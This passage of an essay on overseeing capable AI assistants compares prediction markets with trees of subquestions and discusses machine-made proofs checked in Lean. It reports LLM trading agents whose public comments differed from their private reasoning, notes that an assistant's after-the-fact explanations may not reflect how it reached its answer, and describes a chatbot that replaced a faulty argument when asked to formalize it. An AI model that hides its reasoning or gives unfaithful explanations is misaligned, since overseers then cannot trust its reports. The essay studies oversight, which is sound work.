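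Later evidence is less encouraging. Corgnet, Deck and colleagues, in *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, failed to replicate the earlier successes. They found robust pooling of information in markets that combined features of the original designs, but concluded that pooling is fragile and occurs only in limited circumstances. Galanis cites an analysis of 664 experimental markets in which prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of what traders knew privately.

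### Too few traders and no result

An obscure subquestion may interest only two or three traders, who might never agree on a price. The usual remedy is an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade. In the version Galanis used, the price of a share that pays £1 if the answer is yes is

p = e^(ηy) / (e^(ηy) + e^(ηn))

where y and n are the numbers of yes and no shares outstanding, and η determines how quickly the price moves. With η = 0.01, buying 110 yes shares moves the price from 0.50 to 0.75. Whoever runs a market that opens at 0.50 can lose up to (ln 2)/η, or about £69, which is in effect a payment for the traders' information. For the earlier tree of 364 questions, the bill could reach £25,000.

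A market maker guarantees that people can trade, but not that any of them are informed. If none are, the price may stay at 0.50, and an overseer could mistake it for a forecast. Bad prices can also last. Galanis cites a field experiment in which researchers pushed prices at random in 817 prediction markets and could still detect the effect after 60 days.

Prediction markets also have trouble with results that are years away. If money in the bank earns 5% a year, £1 in ten years is worth about 61p today, so even a trader who is certain that a transit system will succeed has no reason to pay more than 61p for a share that pays £1 in ten years. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) tests paying interest on shares as a remedy, using ten GPT-5.2 agents. In pilot runs, agents with a low tolerance for risk rarely traded and put most or all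 of their money elsewhere, so the researchers removed them, but a real market would lose whatever information such traders had.

If nothing will ever settle the question, the shares never pay out. A market on which design is better has this problem because the city builds only one of them. In Christiano's version, traders avoid the problem by betting on the person's answer, but the market can then be no more reliable than her judgment.

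### Three agents and three signals

Galanis tested whether language models can learn from one another's trades. In each market, three agents took turns betting on a yes-or-no question whose answer depended on three yes-or-no signals. Every agent knew some of the signals and the rule for getting the answer from all three, and together the agents always had enough information to be certain. According to economic theory, fully rational traders would reach the right price in every case. The first 1,772 markets, in January 2026, used eight models.

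| Difficulty | When the answer is yes | Median price of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two signals are yes | Almost 1 |
| Medium | All three are yes (one was no) | Almost 1 |
| Hard | All three are yes (and they were) | 0.73 |
| Very hard | Exactly two are yes (all three were) | 0.50 |

In the very hard case, each agent saw the other two agents' signals, both of which were yes. The first agent should set the price at 0.50, and the others can then infer that the second and third signals aren't both no. If the third signal were no, the second agent would now know that his own was yes, and because he can see that the first is also yes, he would raise the price to 1. When he leaves it at 0.50, the third agent can infer that all three signals are yes and the answer is no. Few teams managed this, and more than 19% of the very hard markets ended with a price that indicated near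 certainty in the wrong answer.

In April, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These markets did better on the three easier versions but not on the hardest, where prices tended to stay near 0.50 instead of moving close to the wrong answer. A price near 0.50 didn't mean the information was missing. Companies have released stronger models since then, so the difficulty with the hardest version may not last.

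An overseer could have avoided such subtle reasoning by asking the agents for their signals and counting the yeses, provided that she knew which signals mattered and the agents told her the truth. Competition made the agents less forthcoming. In 99% of markets, their public comments were on average much shorter than their private reasoning and differed from it in content. Allowing comments did not make prices more accurate. This supports Christiano and colleagues' view that copies whose only aim is to solve the problem should be easier to coordinate than rivals.

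### When a price is enough

Prices suit questions whose answers people will soon observe, and where the relevant knowledge is scattered among people or agents the overseer wouldn't know to ask, such as how many passengers will use a new bus route next month. A tree of subquestions is better when the overseer can list the parts of the question and no later event will settle it, such as whether a quieter street is worth a longer journey.

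How the overseer wants to use the answer also matters. A can manufacturer doesn't need to know why tin costs more. But if the market price implies a 0.7 chance that a transit system will stay within budget, the overseer can't tell from that price whether 50 traders investigated separately or all relied on the same report. In a tree of subquestions, she can read the subanswers and question the doubtful ones.

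A price can still help her decide where to look. Suppose Thiokol's engineers could have bet anonymously on whether a booster joint would fail on Challenger's next flight. A price of 0.1 would have reached Aldrich without going through Mulloy. Aldrich wouldn't have learned about the O-rings or the cold from it, but he would have had a reason to phone the engineers. But the organizers would have had to cancel the bets if NASA called off the flight, so the engineers would have earned nothing from a warning that worked.

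A distilled assistant's answer is as bare as a price, and reasons supplied separately would help the overseer only if she could understand them.

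## Machine-made proofs and what their readers understand

Mathematicians have recently received more proofs than they can absorb. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, mostly produced by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and an average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

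Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, so these results did not come from a question tree. But their readers were in much the same position as an overseer with an answer she couldn't have produced, except that a computer could check some of the proofs, an advantage she usually lacks.

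### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for stating and proving theorems. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps and the axioms. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported that 127 of the 372 results had proofs in Lean at first. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) later reported Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results.

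A proof that Lean accepts is about as certain as anything in mathematics, but it proves only the formal statement, and someone still has to check that this statement means what people intended. Familiar symbols can be misleading. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. A reader who doesn't know this could mistake a trivial theorem for a surprising one. A proof can also rest on an extra axiom that assumes the conclusion.

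Even when the formal statement is right, the written paper may contain a different argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof relied on this factorization:

x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)²

The factorization is wrong, since at x = 0 the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. When they asked the chatbot to put the argument into Lean, it returned a valid proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof, which showed that the theorem was true but did not check the chatbot's original argument.

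Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, announced in September 2026. The problem, which carries a $1 million Millennium Prize, asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest theorem in the Lean code requires five and is therefore weaker. Another estimate differs from its Lean counterpart in both content and method of proof.

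Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But anyone who reads the paper to learn why the equations break down may be studying an argument that nobody has checked.

### What mathematicians have confirmed since

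OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and that the other two used that manuscript's construction. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he thinks some of the proofs without Lean code contain errors, possibly serious ones.

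Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 number theory manuscripts. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof. Even specialists could not follow some of the papers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution of one of his favorite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight into the bin.

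Experts gave the most attention to two manuscripts about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers which states that all the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function have real part exactly 1/2. One manuscript claims that none has a real part above 7/8, and the other proves the weaker bound of 11/12. kwnorton (2026), in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, reports that Alexander Dunn, whose earlier techniques contributed to the work, believed in October that the 11/12 manuscript was correct, though he and others were still reviewing it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) notes that human experts had unpacked this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs.

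On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organizations that support Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof a day later.

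HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) describes how Sutherland checked the proof. He compiled all 175,187 files and ran several independent proof checkers. He confirmed that the proof was of the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib defines it and used only Lean's three standard axioms. He also tested whether it could be used to prove other statements equivalent to the hypothesis, which is a good way to catch a faulty definition.

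The full hypothesis implies both weaker bounds, so mathematicians now know that the conclusions of the two October manuscripts are true. But Alpöge's proof doesn't show whether the arguments in those manuscripts are correct.

### A proof nobody can survey

Since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-color theorem, philosophers have discussed proofs too long to read. The theorem states that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring regions always differ. If it were false, there would be a smallest map that needs five colors. Appel and Haken drew up a list of well over a thousand arrangements of regions and showed that such a map must contain at least one of them. The computer then took more than 1,000 hours to show that the map couldn't contain any of them, so no such map exists.

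Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof, that is, to go through all of it and see that it works. Nobody could do this with the computer's part of the four-color proof. To accept the theorem, people have to rely on evidence that the machine worked properly, and that evidence comes from experience, as it does in physics. He concluded that accepting the theorem changes what counts as a proof and brings a kind of experiment into mathematics.

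Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians with a brilliant colleague called Simon. Simon proves so much that the others start to accept "Simon says" as justification for results they can't follow. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, and that any difference must come from our evidence that computers are reliable.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people check whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. On his view, the computer gave mathematicians a new way of checking proofs but didn't change the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker added that mathematicians already rely on experience when they trust a long hand calculation. Surveying a proof can also miss errors. Alfred Kempe published a short proof of the four-color theorem in 1879, and people accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the mistake.

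I find nothing in Tymoczko's argument that defeats these replies where knowledge is concerned, and formal checking has made them stronger.

In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished checking a later version of the four-color proof in Coq, a system similar to Lean, so readers no longer have to trust the original programs.

But mathematicians who survey a proof also learn why the theorem is true, which they can't learn from a proof checker. Someone reading one line of Alpöge's proof every second, eight hours a day, would need 603 days to finish. Alpöge said he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics." According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, mathematicians will spend months studying the proof for insights, now that they know it is correct.

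### Knowing that and understanding why

In October OpenAI announced another proof, a partial solution to a Millennium Prize problem about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They declared themselves satisfied, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

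Pritchard gives a simpler example. A house burns down, and a fire officer tells a child that faulty wiring caused it. The child now knows why the house burned down, but if she has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, she doesn't understand why it burned down.

The philosopher Alison Hills proposes that someone who understands why p is true can do several things:

- follow another person's explanation of p;
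- explain p in her own words;
- draw the conclusion p from the reasons for it;
- do the same in a similar case, where the reasons and the conclusion are slightly different.

Other philosophers emphasize questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The child knows what caused the fire, but she can't say whether the house would have burned down if the power had been off.

Hills and Linda Zagzebski doubt that one person can pass understanding directly to another. A teacher can state the reasons, but the student has to see for herself how they support the conclusion. Federica Malfatti argues that understanding depends on other people much as knowledge does. An adult who hears about the faulty wiring immediately understands why the fire started, because she already knows that a damaged wire can overheat. She probably learned that from other people too, and has never tested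 it.

Both sides seem partly right. Other people can supply the explanation and most of the background, but learners have to take the last step themselves. This would explain why the same sentence gives the adult understanding and the child only knowledge. It also means that an overseer can't get understanding just by asking for a longer report.

### What an overseer could explain

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a tram or a bus line would be better value for a city, and receives four subanswers:

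| | Trips per day | Cost per year | Yearly cost per daily trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tram | 30,000 | £36 million | £1,200 |
| Bus | 20,000 | £20 million | £1,000 |

She can explain in her own words why the bus is better value. She can also say that the tram would be better value if it cost £29 million, since that is about £967 per daily trip. But she can't say what would happen if the main hospital moved, because the figure of 30,000 doesn't show where anyone is going. Her understanding goes only one level down. The user of a distilled assistant, who receives only the word "bus", can't pass any of the tests.

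Suppose the overseer reads down the branch about the tram's passengers. She finds that 8,000 of the 30,000 trips would start in a housing estate that the city hasn't approved, and that the workers counted only journeys to work. She can then say what would happen to the tram if the city rejected the estate. To say what would happen to the bus, she would have to read another branch.

Reading one branch is a poor way to find random slips. In the earlier tree of 364 questions, an overseer who follows one path to the bottom and reads all three subanswers at each level sees 15 of the 363 subanswers, including only three of the 243 leaves. She would miss a slip at a random leaf about 99% of the time.

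Reading a small sample works much better for finding habits that all the workers share, even though such correlated errors make voting less useful. If copies of one assistant counted only journeys to work for the tram, they probably did the same for the bus. The overseer can discover this from a single branch if she doesn't share the habit.

She does have to read the subanswers that led to the result. If she instead asks the assistant afterwards why the bus is better, it may give a plausible argument that played no part in producing its answer, much as the Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code contain different proofs. The argument may also have flaws that nobody can find.

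### Learning from a stronger player

An overseer may be unable to understand a much more capable assistant's reasons, however many branches she reads. Chess is a good place to test this because programs have been far stronger than people for years.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to teach grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for patterns in the program's internal activity that corresponded to ideas about how to play. They kept an idea only if a weaker version of the program could learn it from examples and it seemed to be missing from human games.

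Four leading grandmasters then went through three stages:

1. They solved puzzles based on these ideas, without help.
2. They saw the moves that AlphaZero would have chosen in those positions.
3. They solved new puzzles based on the same ideas.

All four improved from the first stage to the third, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. They received no explanation in words, so they had to work out the ideas from the moves. Solving new puzzles is close to Hills's test of a similar case, so the result is some evidence that people can gain understanding from a system stronger than they are.

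This is only weak evidence, though. Each stage had roughly a dozen puzzles, so the smallest improvement amounts to about one puzzle. The study also had no control group of grandmasters who practiced without seeing AlphaZero's moves. And the participants were some of the best players in the world, with more background than almost any other student has.

Trials with ordinary learners had mixed results. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports on nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey who practiced mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students who used an ordinary chat version scored 48% higher on practice problems than those without AI, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without it. Another version, which gave hints that teachers had helped design and avoided giving away answers, raised practice scores by 127% and largely removed the harm on the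 exam, though its users did no better there than students who had practiced without AI.

In another study published in 2025, Gregory Kestin and colleagues got a better result with 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student learned one topic in a class with plenty of discussion and exercises, and another at home with an AI tutor. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and usually in less time. The researchers carefully designed the tutor to lead students through the material and gave it worked solutions, so it was less likely to make mistakes.

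*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, reports the trial most relevant to an overseer. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. The half who could use an AI assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a quiz afterwards they scored 50%, compared with 67% for those who had worked without AI. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill someone would need to supervise an AI programmer.

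How the programmers used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who left the coding to it mostly scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain things scored 65% or more. But the programmers chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

Together, the trials suggest that people can learn a lot from an AI system that makes them do some of the thinking, and little from one that just gives them the answer. Iterated amplification trains the assistant to just give answers, so an overseer who wanted to understand more over time would have to arrange for that separately.

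### Whether reliable answers are enough

Perhaps she doesn't need to understand more. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". The 17-million-line proof establishes all of them, and a mathematician can use them without understanding any of its lines. This is vicarious knowledge with a computer near the end of the chain, and it seems perfectly good. Someone who insisted on understanding every result before using it would get very little done.

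Some mathematicians reply that this misses the purpose of their work. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 Fields Medalists published an open letter, which more than 8,000 colleagues have since signed. Hindustan Times reports that they warned that AI companies risked closing off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. Peter Woit argues in *Slopocalypse* that mathematicians get credit for solving problems because solving them is a proxy for new understanding. An AI company that solves hundreds of problems can therefore get credit without providing that understanding.

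A city council has less reason to care about this, because it wants a good transit system and would accept one that nobody could explain. For the council, the stronger objection is that an overseer who doesn't understand the subject can't tell when she has asked the wrong question. In the example, the bus might be better value for journeys to work, and every subanswer might be correct. But if half the people who need better transport are pensioners, students and parents with small children, the comparison leaves them out, and making the answers more reliable wouldn't change that.

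The Yang–Mills committee didn't understand the whole proof, but its members knew the problem well enough to tell whether the Lean statement matched it. Sutherland could do the same for the Riemann hypothesis. So an overseer who understands the question may be able to oversee the work without understanding the answer.

That requirement is much easier to meet in mathematics than elsewhere. People had agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis says long before anyone could prove it, and Mathlib already contained a definition. There is no comparable definition of a good transit system, and people often discover what they want from one only when they see what the options would involve. An overseer who reads only the top level will see little of that.

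She can ask the assistant whether her question leaves anything out, and it may well list things she wouldn't have thought of. She then has to decide which of them matter. For that she needs to know how the important subanswers depend on the facts, but she doesn't need to read the whole tree. If she has five subquestions, she could use the last to ask which fact, if changed, would reverse the answer, and then read down the branch where that fact appears.
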